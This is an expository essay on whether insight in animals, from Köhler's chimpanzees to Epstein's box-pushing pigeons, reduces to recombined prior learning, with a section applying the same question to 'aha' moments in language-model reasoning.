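# Insight as Recombined Learning: Animal Problem Solving and How to Judge Novelty in Language Models

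## What insight means, and the case that it is old learning

Insight, in the study of animal behaviour, means solving a problem suddenly and without visible trial and error. In people, it also means seeing the problem differently and feeling an "aha" when the answer arrives. For about a century, psychologists have disagreed over whether such solutions require a separate mental faculty or can be explained by ordinary learning, acquired earlier and combined on the spot. Researchers now have much the same disagreement about language models.

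### Köhler's chimpanzees and Thorndike's cats

In the best-known case, from January 1914, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler shut six young chimpanzees in a smooth-walled room at a research station on Tenerife. A banana hung from the ceiling in one corner, and a wooden box stood about two and a half metres from it. All six jumped for the fruit and fell short. One of them, Sultan, soon stopped jumping and paced up and down. Köhler (1925) describes in *The Mentality of Apes* how Sultan then stopped in front of the box, seized it, tipped it across the floor towards the banana, climbed on and leapt. He took his first bite about five minutes after the banana was hung up, but only seconds after he stopped at the box.

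Koko's case is less tidy than Sultan's. Koko, a male of about three, got a small box as a toy, pushed it around and sat on it. Just over an hour later, Köhler hung fruit on a wall out of his reach, with the box a few metres away. Koko jumped, tried to lasso the fruit with his rope, and now and then gave the box a faint shove while looking at the fruit. After nearly a quarter of an hour, and after Köhler had added a piece of orange, he dragged the box over and climbed up. Minutes later, Köhler moved the fruit about three metres along the wall. Koko hauled the box most of the way, stopped a quarter of a metre short, and ended up knocking it about in a rage. He took nineteen days to solve the problem again, and this time he retained the solution. This record is hard to explain as either insight or simple reward learning. An ape that had grasped what the box was for should not have lost the idea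 so quickly, and a simple reward account predicts that getting the fruit would make him more likely to drag the box again.

Köhler judged insight by the shape of the behaviour. He had watched hens zigzag along a wire fence until they happened to reach a point where the way round was short. He had also watched a dog in a similar spot hesitate, turn right round and run to the food in one smooth curve. He argued that a lucky success is made up of separate movements that start, stop and change direction, while a real solution runs without a break and usually begins with a jolt. His criterion of insight was therefore "the appearance of a complete solution" that fits the whole layout of the scene. The pause before a solution mattered because he thought the ape was using it to survey that layout. A colleague who favoured explanations by chance once watched Sultan make three attempts at a problem.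 The visitor was most impressed by the period that followed, when Sultan slowly scratched his head and moved little but his eyes.

Köhler reported that when the fruit hung too high for one box, Sultan fetched a second, waved it about in the air near the first, and then dashed it against the wall. Köhler thought the idea of putting another box on top came to the apes as a real solution, but he conceded that getting the boxes to stay there was mostly muddle and luck. Later accounts, including *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026), often give a more flattering version in which Sultan suddenly stacks several crates.

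Köhler was arguing against the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) reported shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes with food in sight outside. A simple act, such as pulling a loop or pressing a lever, opened the door. A young cat would squeeze at the gaps, bite the bars and claw at anything loose for eight or ten minutes without stopping, until a claw happened to catch the loop. Over repeated trials, the pleasure of success "stamped in" the movement that worked, while the others dropped away. Cat 12's times in a box with a wire loop at the front fell unevenly, with no apparent moment of understanding. It took 160 seconds on the first trial, then 30, 90 and 60, and was down to 11 by the tenth and 7 on the last of its 24 trials.

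Köhler thought the design of Thorndike's boxes guaranteed the result. In some boxes the cat could not see how the loop connected to the door, and in one Thorndike himself let the cat out whenever it licked itself. An animal cannot show insight into a mechanism it cannot see. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to another of Thorndike's findings. Cats learned to escape from a few boxes almost at once, including one that opened when they pulled a string just outside the bars. Thorndike thought they learned this quickly because the pull was close to what a trapped cat does anyway. So sudden improvement can come from plain reward learning, and we cannot tell from suddenness alone whether Köhler or Thorndike was right.

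The cats also illustrate some basic terms. Reward learning strengthens an act that brings a reward. The cat claws the loop, gets out and eats, and next time claws sooner. Extinction weakens a learned act that no longer brings a reward. If the loop is unhooked from the bolt, a trained cat will claw at it for a while and then give up. Generalisation carries a learned act over to a new situation that resembles the old one. Thorndike found that a cat that had clawed its way out of one box was more inclined to claw, and less inclined to squeeze through gaps, when he put it in a different box.

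### Two meanings of one word

Psychologists who study people and psychologists who study animals use "insight" for different things, as the philosopher Eli Shupe argues in *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024). In the nine-dot puzzle, a standard test for people, the solver must join a square of nine dots with four straight strokes without lifting the pencil. Most solvers get stuck because they assume the lines must stay inside the square. Researchers look for that impasse, a restructured view of the problem (the lines may run past the dots), and an "aha" feeling. They rely most on the "aha" feeling, which they detect by asking solvers about it.

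Researchers can't ask an animal whether it had an insight, so they mostly rely on a 1956 definition by the ornithologist William Thorpe, who described insight as a sudden, new and useful response "not arrived at by trial behavior". Shupe observes that, in practice, an animal counts as insightful if nobody can explain its success by trial and error or, more broadly, by associative learning, the linking of events and acts through past experience.

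Shupe gives several reasons not to equate insight as defined in animal research with insight in people. Many researchers now suspect that associative processes account for much of human insight, so the animal definition, which excludes those processes, may exclude the human mechanism. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg (2021) make the same objection from within animal research in *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines*. They call the exclusion a misconception because insight can draw on weak or distant associations learned long before.

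Her next reason is that Thorpe's definition is too broad. She imagines a tall cook who, after a back injury, can no longer reach the pancake mix on the top shelf. The cook thinks for a bit, fetches a chair, climbs up and knocks the box down with a cane. The solution is new, it follows a failed attempt, and the cook carries it out smoothly, so it counts as insight by Thorpe's standard. Yet the cook was never stuck, felt no "aha" and never had to drop a false assumption. Shupe suspects that most animal successes are like this, and would involve no "aha" even if we could detect one.

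The pancake example is a little less decisive than it looks, because Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg cite human studies in which people reached insight with no impasse, or with no great surge of feeling. The absence of those two signs therefore can't settle whether the cook had an insight, though the missing change of view still counts against it. These studies also don't undermine Shupe's broader demand that a capacity shared by humans and animals should have one description that fits both. Vision meets this demand, since a snake and a person both process light. She doubts that anyone can write such a description for insight as researchers now test for it.

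Shupe still accepts that some animal performances are hard to explain by association, such as those of apes that added water to a tube to float a peanut within reach. She would credit these to means-end reasoning, in which the animal takes an intermediate step because it sees that the step serves the goal. So one can give up the word "insight" without accepting that old learning explains everything.

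### The deflationary argument

A deflationary explanation accounts for clever behaviour by simpler processes than the ones first proposed. Applied to insight, the argument runs as follows.

1. Before the test, the animal had already learned each component skill that the solution needs. (Needs evidence.)
2. Known learning processes can join those skills for the first time during the test, quickly and without visible trial and error. (Needs evidence.)
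3. So the solution requires no further faculty of insight. (An inference from steps 1 and 2.)

Evidence for step 1 has to come from the animal's training history, meaning everything it learned before the test. Köhler admitted he knew little about his apes' early lives. They had spent several years wild in West Africa, and he took it for granted that they had all handled sticks there. Most of them had been watched closely at his station only since the start of 1913. Koko had pushed a box around on the day of his first test. But as Köhler pointed out, an ape can handle a stick without having learned to rake in food with it, so his record neither establishes nor refutes step 1. To settle the question, an experimenter has to control the animals' relevant learning.

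For step 2, Rodrigues and colleagues describe two candidate processes. In functional generalisation, an animal treats a new object like a trained one because both have played a similar role, not because they look alike. In automatic chaining, one behaviour changes the scene so that it triggers the next learned behaviour. Suppose an animal has learned to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb a box that stands under food. If it now treats hanging food as a target, it will push the box there. The box is then under the food, which is the scene in which the animal has learned to climb. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who trained pigeons on the parts of such a task, proposed with his colleagues that these two processes fully explain insight. Step 2 is the weaker claim that they can produce it.

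Köhler objected to an older version of this argument, in which accident produces fragments of behaviour and success preserves the useful sequences. He asked how this could ever produce raking with a stick. An ape that happens to lay the end of a stick behind a banana gets no reward to strengthen that movement, and its next random movement will probably undo it. Chance would have to produce the whole sequence many times before the ape could learn it. This is a good argument against assembly from meaningless fragments. It is much weaker if each part had already earned its own reward, which is the claim in step 1, so the dispute again depends on the animal's training history.

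Step 3 also assumes, though the list doesn't state it, that one should not posit a faculty where known processes are enough. Köhler rejected this premise, writing that a science only a few decades old has no duty to make do with the first few principles it happened to find. Even if the premise is right, the argument shows only that a separate faculty isn't required, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't exist. A pigeon that moves a box under a banana by chaining shows one way to solve the problem, but Sultan may have used another. Whether a solution built from old parts should be called new is a separate dispute.

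### Why people say the same of language models

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings, that produces text a small piece at a time. Developers usually train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and in doing so picks up facts, styles and methods. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to rewarded outputs, much as escape strengthened the cat's clawing. The deflationary argument is easy to make about language models because the pretraining text is so vast that it probably contains most of the component skills. But "reducible to training" can mean that the model retrieved a stored answer, that it copied behaviour from worked examples, or that it recombined skills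 it had learned separately, and only the last of these matches the argument about Sultan.

Models trained in this way often write out their reasoning before they answer, and some break off with a "Wait" and start again. Observers of the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took such breaks for "aha" moments. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether the breaks help, using Köhler's chimpanzees as their classic example of real insight. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles, and collected over a million pieces of written reasoning. A second model checked each piece for a change of strategy and found one in about 6.3% of them.

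The smallest model reached the right answer 2.6% of the time when it changed strategy while reasoning, and 16.4% of the time when it didn't. This pooled gap overstates the effect because the changes clustered in the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. On mathematics alone the figures were 14% and 33%, and a gap of about eight percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between problems. On crosswords they found no reliable effect after the same adjustment. But when they reran the mathematics problems with an instruction to reconsider, accuracy rose from 32% to 41%, though some of that gain may come simply from making a second attempt.

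*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) is more favorable, finding that on hard problems, a model that shows such moments gets stuck in repetitive loops less often. The two results can both hold, since a model can stay out of a loop and still not find the answer. It is also unclear what a written "wait" is evidence of. *AhaPro* (2026), a test built on picture-and-word puzzles, treats written reasoning as another output of the model, not as a faithful readout of its internal computation. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accept a similar limit in their own study, because their method depends on explicit cues such as "wait" and "actually", and a model could change its approach without writing one.

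## Experiments that control what the animal has learned

In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch tested whether chimpanzees could use a stick to get food, a problem Köhler thought they could never learn to solve by chance. Four of them failed. Birch then let them play with sticks in their living quarters for three days, and all four succeeded when he tested them again. *「洞察的」問題解決行動に関する行動分析学的視点*, a Japanese review of this research by Sadahiko Nakajima (中島), also describes a 1942 experiment by Jackson in which one young chimpanzee failed the stick test, played with sticks for a total of 28 hours, and then passed.

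As Nakajima points out, neither researcher determined what the apes had learned while playing. They may have learned only that a stick moves things, or they may have practised something very close to raking in food, in which case the second test measured memory more than recombination. Schiller later argued that stick use in chimpanzees is largely instinctive and depends more on maturation than on experience. This objection is not very strong against Birch, because three days allows little maturation, although any improvement could also have come from having a second try at the problem.

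The psychologist Norman Maier had already given rats the relevant experiences separately. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (Epstein, 1985) recounts that Maier taught a rat to climb a pathway to food, and at other times let it explore a room without the pathway. When he put the pathway in the room, the rat readily approached and climbed it, even in the dark. Rats that had not explored the room failed. Maier credited the success to a higher process of joining past experiences, which he thought nobody could break down into simpler processes, rather than to ordinary learning. Both sides can therefore accept that an animal needs certain experiences before it can solve a problem, but the deflationary argument also needs an account of how those experiences are joined.

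### Eleven pigeons and a toy banana

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, tried to provide that account using a small version of Sultan's box problem. They guessed that solving it takes two skills, pushing things towards targets and climbing on things to reach other things. Pigeons normally do neither, so the experimenters could be fairly sure that a bird with either skill had learned it from them. They used eleven adult males, most of which had been used in other laboratory work, but none in a problem-solving experiment.

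To teach pushing, the experimenters used a cardboard box 8 centimetres high and a green spot placed at random points along the base of the chamber wall. They first rewarded aimless pushes, then pecks at the spot, and then looking at the spot and pushing the box towards it. A thin wire kept the box on a straight path in this last stage. Later they removed the wire and gradually moved the box farther from the spot. The three birds with reported times became proficient after eight weeks, one week and four weeks. The banana was never in the chamber during this training. The birds stopped pushing when the spot was absent, because pushing then earned no reward.

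Over the same period, each bird learned to climb onto the box and peck a seven-centimetre toy banana hanging above it. During this training, the experimenters fixed the box in place and never rewarded pecks at the box. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping or flying at it.

For the test, the experimenters hung the banana 41 centimetres above the floor near the edge of the chamber, put the box somewhere else, and left out the green spot. The test required a withheld combination, meaning that the bird had learned each component skill but had never used them together. Three birds with the full training behaved similarly. Each stretched and turned beneath the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, it began pushing the box towards the banana, sighting the banana and correcting its course as it went. It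 stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Epstein later reported times of 49, 67 and 101 seconds.

The table sets these birds beside the other eight. Some of the times come from Nakajima's review.

| What the birds had learned | Birds | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pecking the banana and not jumping at it, but no climbing | 2 | Both stretched towards a banana hung above the box, and neither reached it in 10 minutes |
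| Climbing and pecking, and not jumping, but no pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box in 45 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, not jumping, and pushing without a target | 2 | Both pushed aimlessly; one solved the problem at 14 min 28 s, the other had not after 30 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, not jumping, and pushing towards a target | 4 | All solved it: three in 49, 67 and 101 seconds, one in 24 minutes |
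| Climbing and pecking, and pushing towards a target, but still free to jump | 1 | It jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem at about 7 minutes |

These groups support only limited conclusions. The two birds that had not learned to climb never faced the full problem, because the box was already under the banana and they only had to get onto it. One stumbled onto it and fell off. The birds that pushed without a target make a better comparison, since they had learned everything the quick solvers had except to push the box toward a target. One of them pushed the box around for more than 14 minutes, rarely looking up, before it stopped in the right place, climbed and pecked the banana. A bird can therefore solve the problem by luck without directed pushing, and Epstein and colleagues concluded only that this skill was probably critical to an efficient solution.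 Extinguishing the jumps seems to save time, but the last bird in the table solved the problem without that training.

The 24-minute success is harder to interpret. The bird made no progress for 20 minutes under 1,000 watts of extra lighting, which the experimenters had added for filming. After they turned the lights down, it solved the problem in just under four minutes. The lights may well have caused the delay, but nobody had planned that comparison, and Epstein's later summaries omit the bird. Epstein (1984), in *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving*, counts three birds with the relevant training and three successes.

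That letter replied to a researcher named Pastore, who thought Epstein should have cited his earlier work with a canary. According to Epstein, the canary needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly into place, so it had learned the whole sequence through reward, much as Thorndike's cats did. None of Epstein's pigeons had ever earned food for pushing the box with the banana in view.

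### Why the birds pushed towards the banana

Epstein and colleagues also offered a tentative moment-by-moment account of the test. At the start, the bird sees parts of both the scene where it learned to peck the banana and the scene where it learned to push the box. The two habits compete, which produces the stretching and looking about that observers took for puzzlement. Reaching for the banana fades first, because the bird has recently learned that a banana out of reach brings no food. As the bird turns more towards the box, it sees almost what it used to see when pushing was rewarded, apart from the missing green spot, and it starts to push. Once the box is under the banana, the bird is back in the scene where climbing and pecking brought food, so it climbs and pecks, a link called automatic chaining.

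Epstein and colleagues said it was unclear why the birds pushed the box towards the banana rather than in some other direction. Their best guess was functional generalisation, in which the bird treats the banana like the green spot because it has earned food by responding to both. They had some evidence from a pilot study, in which two birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot, but had never pecked the banana, did not push it towards the banana in a test. The experimenters then taught them to peck the banana and repeated the test in three two-minute trials, with the banana in a different place each time. Both birds now looked at the banana and pushed the box towards it. Physical resemblance can't explain the change, because the banana looked no more like the green spot after the birds had learned to peck it.

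Epstein and colleagues credit the psychologist Neal Miller with a rival explanation, that the bird's tendency to peck towards the banana may simply add to its pushes and steer them that way. The pilot result fits this explanation equally well, because teaching a bird to peck the banana would also create that tendency.

An experiment by Luciano (1991) distinguishes between the two explanations. Luciano taught two pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and two others to push it away from the spot. If a tendency to peck the banana steers the box, all four should push towards the banana. If the banana has taken over the role of the spot, the birds trained to push away from the spot should also push away from the banana. Both birds trained to push towards the spot pushed towards the banana. Of the other two, one pushed away from the banana and one never pushed the box. The bird that pushed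 away is the best evidence for functional generalisation in any of these experiments, but it is only one bird.

None of Luciano's four birds solved the whole problem. In the final tests they performed the right acts in the wrong order, and the bird that came closest stood on the box with its back to the banana. Learning to push the wrong way can't explain the failures, because the birds that pushed towards the spot failed too. Luciano suspected that the order depended on how often each act had earned food during training. A fifth pigeon solved the problem in a separate experiment, although Luciano had never extinguished its jumping.

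Automatic chaining may not be needed to explain why the birds stop pushing. Epstein and colleagues proposed that the sight of the box under the banana sets off the climb, which ends the pushing. But the two pilot birds, which had never learned to climb, also stopped near the banana. If the birds treat the banana like the spot, having learned to push a box to the spot may be enough to make them stop at the banana.

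Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, ran into this problem when they repeated the experiment. Their pigeon 2B had learned to push a box to a black dot and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a banana. In its first test it pushed the box over nearly the whole floor for 20 minutes. The box was often close to the banana, but the bird kept pushing instead of climbing up to peck. Cook and Fowler reread the 1984 paper and saw that they had skipped a step, which was to let the bird push without reward when the dot was absent. They had also always fed it the moment the box reached the dot, so it may have learned only to push until food arrived.

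The experimenters added two five-minute periods without the dot to each session, and made the bird wait two seconds at the dot before feeding it. After six such sessions, 2B solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. A second pigeon, 1A, had this revised training before its first test and succeeded in 166 seconds. So a bird that has learned to push to a target, climb and peck can still fail because of when it was fed during training. Step 1 of the deflationary argument, that the animal had already learned each component skill, therefore requires a more detailed description of training than a list of skills.

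### Three skills, then four

In the 1984 experiment, the birds had learned climbing and pecking as a single sequence, so the test ended in a scene they already knew. Epstein next taught one pigeon three separate behaviours: climbing a box, pecking a banana within reach and pushing a box towards a spot. The training took 28 hours over 11 weeks. This bird had never seen a box under a banana, so the final step of the old explanation no longer applied.

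The bird still solved the problem in about a minute, but clumsily. After about 20 seconds of apparent confusion, it pushed the box to the banana, overshot, and nudged the box about for nearly 18 seconds. At 50 seconds it began to climb. On top of the box, it faced away from the banana, made a preening movement, stumbled, flapped, turned round and pecked. Epstein thought the bird had stopped pushing because pushing went unrewarded, and had then returned to climbing, another act that had previously been rewarded. He called this return of older behaviour resurgence. In his view, the bird had not climbed in order to peck. It had learned to peck the banana, and did so when it happened to turn and see it.

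Epstein judged this performance neither especially insightful nor trial and error, and he thought few real performances are purely one or the other. That seems right, and it corrects the idea that recombination always looks like Sultan's leap. His account of this bird is less secure. He reasoned that a box on its own had been the cue for climbing, so the bird should have been inclined to climb as soon as it faced the box. It didn't climb then, but he predicted that other birds would. An account fitted to one videotape after the event is easy to adjust in this way, which is one reason Epstein also tried to write the processes as equations.

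In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) put the box behind a clear door. Another pigeon had separately learned to open the door, push the box towards a spot, climb onto the box, and peck the banana. It pecked the door open early in the test but kept pecking at it after it was fully open, and started pushing the box out only after 107 seconds. Halfway across the chamber it climbed onto the box and stretched for the banana, which was out of reach, then got down and pecked at the door again. It eventually pushed the box back and forth around the right spot for more than 50 seconds, climbed up, and pecked the banana at 237 seconds.

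This was Epstein's first and only attempt with four skills, and he argued that a success would matter even if other pigeons failed. It shows that four separately trained skills can combine without further training, but not how often they do. Epstein listed ways such a performance could go wrong. For example, the box could easily have got stuck behind the open door, or the bird could have tried a useful act too early, received nothing for it, and given it up before it would have worked.

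In a 1983 experiment that Nakajima describes, a pigeon also used the box as a tool. It had learned to push the box towards a green spot and, separately, to peck a metal plate through a gap in a wall. Epstein and Medalie then moved the plate back, out of the pigeon's reach. The pigeon pushed the box into the gap and touched the plate with it.

Researchers have since used the approach with animals other than pigeons. Rodrigues and colleagues credit Neves Filho and colleagues with demonstrating automatic chaining in rats, capuchin monkeys and crows. The 2016 capuchin study examined how training history affected the monkeys' ability to make a tool to solve a problem. In passages that Shupe quotes, Neves Filho and colleagues explain insight as "the spontaneous interconnection of previously acquired behavioral repertoires", but they define an insightful solution by its form, as a sudden, new performance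 rather than steady improvement by trial and error. By that definition, a monkey that suddenly combines old skills in this way has shown insight whether or not it understood why its solution worked.

### Do the pigeons know what the box is for?

A pigeon that pushes a box under a banana might be using the means-end reasoning that Shupe credits to some apes. Epstein's groups do not rule this out, because even a bird that understood the problem perfectly would have needed to learn how to push. Cook and Fowler therefore looked for a case where understanding and chaining predict different behaviour.

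The experiment used two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel in the middle and blunt metal prongs around the edge so that a bird could not stand on it. The pigeons had learned to push both boxes to the dot, and did so about equally well. They had learned to climb on other boxes, which were red or unpainted. In the test, both blue boxes stood at the same distance from an out-of-reach banana. A bird that understood what the box was for should have pushed the flat one, while a bird guided only by past rewards had equal reason to push either.

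Pigeon 1A had already solved the ordinary problem but now failed two tests of about ten minutes each. It moved both boxes without a clear preference. In the first test it moved the useless box 138 centimetres in total and the useful one 108. In the second it moved the useless box 237 centimetres and the useful one 335.

Pigeon 3L's results are harder to interpret. It solved the two-box problem in all three tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds. In the first test it concentrated on the flat box, and Cook and Fowler admit that this met the standard they had set in advance for means-end reasoning. They discounted it because the bird had pushed the flat box nearly six metres, often away from the banana, and may have got it into place by accident. In the second test the bird moved the useless box farther than the useful one. When it had only the flat box, it solved the problem in 24 seconds, and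 92% of its movements brought the box closer to the banana. It could also tell the boxes apart, since it quickly learned to push only the useless box when only that box earned food. A third pigeon did very little and never solved the two-box problem, but Cook and Fowler never checked whether it could solve the one-box version.

These results favour chaining, though not conclusively. The birds had never stood on either blue box, so they may not have known which one would hold them, even if they could reason from means to ends. Cook and Fowler concede that climbing practice on the flat box might have helped, but reply that the need for such practice is partly their point. This reply does not distinguish between not knowing what an object can do and being unable to use that knowledge. Letting the birds try standing on both boxes before the test would separate the two.

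Another of their tests shows how hard it is to choose between the explanations. Two pigeons learned to stand on a red box that was fixed to the floor. They had never pushed it, but when they found it away from the banana, both began by pushing it, and they solved the problem in 470 and 586 seconds. Cook and Fowler allow that the pigeons may have had some idea of what boxes are for, or that pushing may have carried over from the unpainted box, which had the same shape and had also earned them food.

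### The same test on a touchscreen

All of these experiments depend on observers judging whether a bird looks puzzled or purposeful. Rodrigues and colleagues built a version that records every move. Their pigeons steered a Pac-Man figure around a screen one step at a time by pecking small circles beside it. The birds first learned to steer it to a banana, going round any barriers. They then learned, in a different layout, to send it through portals that carried it across the screen to a green dot. They needed a portal on about 30% of those trials, and by the end of training their first choice was correct 61% of the time, against about 30% by chance. They had never seen the portals and the banana together.

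Eight pigeons began training. Two dropped out while learning to steer, and three more during barrier training. The other three, Herriot, Wario and Yoshi, reached the tests after an average of 92 sessions. In the first three puzzles, a wall cut the screen in two, and the pigeon could reach the banana only through a portal. In the fourth, the portals only led away from the banana. In the fifth, the route through the portal and the route around the barrier took the same number of steps. The table shows each bird's first attempt at each puzzle and counts any move off the best route as a misstep.

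| Puzzle | Herriot | Wario | Yoshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: portal needed | Solved with 2 missteps | Solved with 4 missteps | Solved with 1 misstep |
| II: portal needed, sides swapped | Paused 15 seconds, got stuck in a corner, went through the portal and straight back, then solved it | Solved perfectly in 11 seconds | Paused 24 seconds, then solved it almost perfectly |
| III: portal needed, behind a second barrier | Stepped towards the banana first, then corrected and solved it | Went to the corner nearest the banana, then turned back and solved it | Stepped towards the banana first, then corrected and solved it |
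| IV: portals no use | Headed for a portal, turned back, and solved it with 8 extra steps | Headed for a portal, turned back, and solved it with 6 extra steps | Went through the portals 11 times over about 4.5 minutes and took 34 extra steps |
| V: both routes equal | Solved by portal | Solved by portal | Solved by portal |

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the birds showed insight on the first three puzzles. They report that repeating these puzzles didn't significantly reduce the number of extra steps the birds took, whereas learning by trial and error should have. This is weak evidence because there were only three birds and their scores were erratic. All three also responded within 0.8 seconds on Puzzle I, so if this was insight, it came without the pause to survey the problem that impressed Köhler.

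Only Puzzle I strictly tests a withheld combination. The birds received food each time Pac-Man reached the banana, so by Puzzle II they had already earned food for using a portal to get there. Success on Puzzle I also may not require a bird to treat the banana like the green dot. The portals had often led to food in training, and a bird simply drawn to them would also have got past the wall. Later behavior suggests such an attraction. Yoshi looped through the portals on Puzzle IV, and Herriot and Wario, which had avoided them on their first attempt, did the same on their second. All three birds chose the portal on Puzzle V, where it gave no advantage.

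Rodrigues and colleagues compared their birds mainly with a program that moved at random. Beating that program shows that the birds were steering, but not which parts of their training they needed. Groups with part of the training missing could have addressed that, as they did in 1984. The touchscreen adds a full record of wrong turns, which any later experiment with missing-skill groups could use.

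### What the pigeons can't tell us about other animals

By a rough count, thirteen pigeons in the box experiments of Epstein, Luciano, and Cook and Fowler learned some form of directed pushing, climbing and pecking, and then faced a single box and a banana out of reach. Eleven solved the problem, one of them only after extra training. This is good evidence for step 2 of the deflationary argument, that separately trained skills can combine during a test, often within two minutes. The two pigeons that failed, both in Luciano's experiments, show that having the skills doesn't guarantee they will combine.

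The evidence about missing skills is weaker, since only two birds had each incomplete training history in the 1984 study. If half of all pigeons could solve the problem without having learned to push, two birds picked at random would still both fail a quarter of the time. The result is believable mostly because we already knew that pigeons don't push boxes unless somebody teaches them to.

The same fact limits what the pigeon experiments can show about apes. Koko pushed a box around and sat on it within an hour of first getting one. Epstein and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees and children have probably had the relevant experiences before they succeed at such problems. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what those individuals had learned. Their learning may also have been of a different kind. The pigeons learned each skill for food, usually over weeks, while Birch's chimpanzees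 learned what they needed from three days of play with sticks. An account based on separately rewarded acts doesn't yet explain what the chimpanzees learned in those three days.

Even if a pigeon can't understand what a flat-topped box is for, a crow might. Cook and Fowler note that several crows and parrots do well on physical problems that seem to call for means-end reasoning, and that pigeons are unusually poor at handling objects with their beaks or feet. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg draw the more modest conclusion from the 1984 experiment that an animal can use some other process to solve a problem designed for insight. So when an ape or a crow with an unrecorded past solves such a problem, its success alone doesn't show which process it used.

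## Formal models of how learned behaviours combine

Epstein's generativity theory holds that a new situation makes several old behaviours likely at the same time, and that new sequences come out of the competition between them. Epstein was dissatisfied with his own account of how the pigeons solved the box problem, in which the bird loses interest in the banana, then pushes, then climbs, as though each process finished before the next began. In *Animal Cognition as the Praxist Views It* (1985), he argued that all the processes act on all the behaviours at once, and he wrote equations to track them.

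### Four equations

The theory follows the probability of each behaviour through many short steps of time, called cycles. Let yₙ be the probability of one behaviour at cycle n, and y′ₙ the probability of some other behaviour at the same cycle. Epstein (1999), in *Generativity Theory*, gives four rules:

- Extinction: yₙ₊₁ = yₙ − εyₙ
- Reinforcement: yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + α(1 − yₙ)
- Resurgence: yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + (1 − yₙ)(−λ)y′ₙ, when λ is negative and y′ₙ is lower than y′ₙ₋₁
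- Automatic chaining: yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + (1 − yₙ)λy′ₙ, when λ is positive and y′ₙ is higher than y′ₙ₋₁

The constant ε sets how fast an unrewarded behaviour fades, and α how fast reward strengthens it. The constant λ has its own value for each pair of behaviours, y and y′. If λ is negative, y comes back when y′ stops working, as when someone whose doorknob won't turn starts kicking the door. If λ is positive, doing y′ creates the conditions for y. A computer applies the rules to every behaviour, then uses the results to start the next cycle.

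In this example with made-up numbers, a pigeon faces the box and the out-of-reach banana, and the probabilities are 0.80 for jumping, 0.10 for pushing and 0.05 for climbing. No food arrives, so α doesn't apply, and ε is 0.2 for all three behaviours. λ is −0.5 for the effect of jumping on pushing and 0.8 for the effect of pushing on climbing. The other pairs don't interact, and where two rules apply in one cycle, their changes add up.

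In cycle 1 no behaviour's probability has yet risen or fallen, so only extinction applies and each behaviour loses a fifth of its probability. By cycle 2 jumping has become less likely, so the probability of pushing resurges to 0.08 − 0.016 + (0.92 × 0.5 × 0.64), or about 0.36. By cycle 3 pushing has become more likely, so chaining raises the probability of climbing from 0.03 to 0.30.

| Cycle | Jumping | Pushing | Climbing |
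|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.80** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | **0.64** | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | **0.51** | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.41 | **0.45** | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.47 | **0.49** |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.46 | **0.59** |

The most likely behaviour, in bold, changes from jumping to pushing to climbing, an order nobody trained the bird to follow. But the two values of λ nearly encode that order in advance. The 0.8 represents the fact that pushing can bring the box under the banana. The equations themselves don't include the box, the banana or the direction of pushing. If we lower this constant to 0.5, climbing never becomes more likely than pushing. So how well the theory explains the behaviour depends heavily on where the constants come from.

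From cycle 3 on, the probabilities also add up to more than 1. Epstein (2014), in *On the orderliness of behavioral variability*, allows this and treats a total above 1 as a sign of overload, which people feel as confusion or frustration. People whom his group interrupted at moments of strong competition reported frustration and seemed to have little idea what they would do next. He calls this evidence anecdotal.

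### Two strings and a touchscreen

Epstein tested the theory on thirty students with a problem Maier had devised. Two strings hang from a high ceiling, 4.8 metres apart, and the student has to tie their ends together but can't reach both at once. The solution is to tie a weight to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. Half the students got a short, heavy cylinder with a hook. The others got the same cylinder with a 39-centimetre rod attached, which was still too short to reach the second string.

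Before the experiment, Epstein's group had asked 148 other students what they might do with one of these objects. Of those shown the short one, 80% said they would use it as a weight, and over 80% of those shown the long one said they would reach with it. The group therefore predicted that the long object would slow people down by tempting them to reach. All fifteen students with the short object solved the problem, in 2.75 minutes on average. Only eleven of the fifteen with the long object solved it within the 15-minute limit, and the group's average was 7.25 minutes even when each failure was counted as 15 minutes. The observers recorded 15 instances of reaching with the long object and none with the short one.

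This prediction was made in advance, but it came from the survey, and anyone who knows what people do with long objects could have made it without the equations. To produce curves for the separate behaviours, Epstein took the starting probabilities from data and estimated ε and each λ. The model covered five behaviours, which allows up to twenty values of λ, one for each ordered pair. The curves resembled what the students did, which shows that the equations can describe such a performance but is much weaker evidence that they could have been used to predict it.

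In a later test, people moved a spot across a touchscreen by tapping four patches, one of which did nothing. The model's curves shifted from the first patch to the second, then to the third, and late on to the useless fourth. One subject's taps over five minutes followed that pattern. Epstein calls this a prediction, but he doesn't explain how he set the constants for that person. He had earlier written that the models work with everyone and need "only parametric changes" to fit different individuals, which leaves a lot of room for adjustment.

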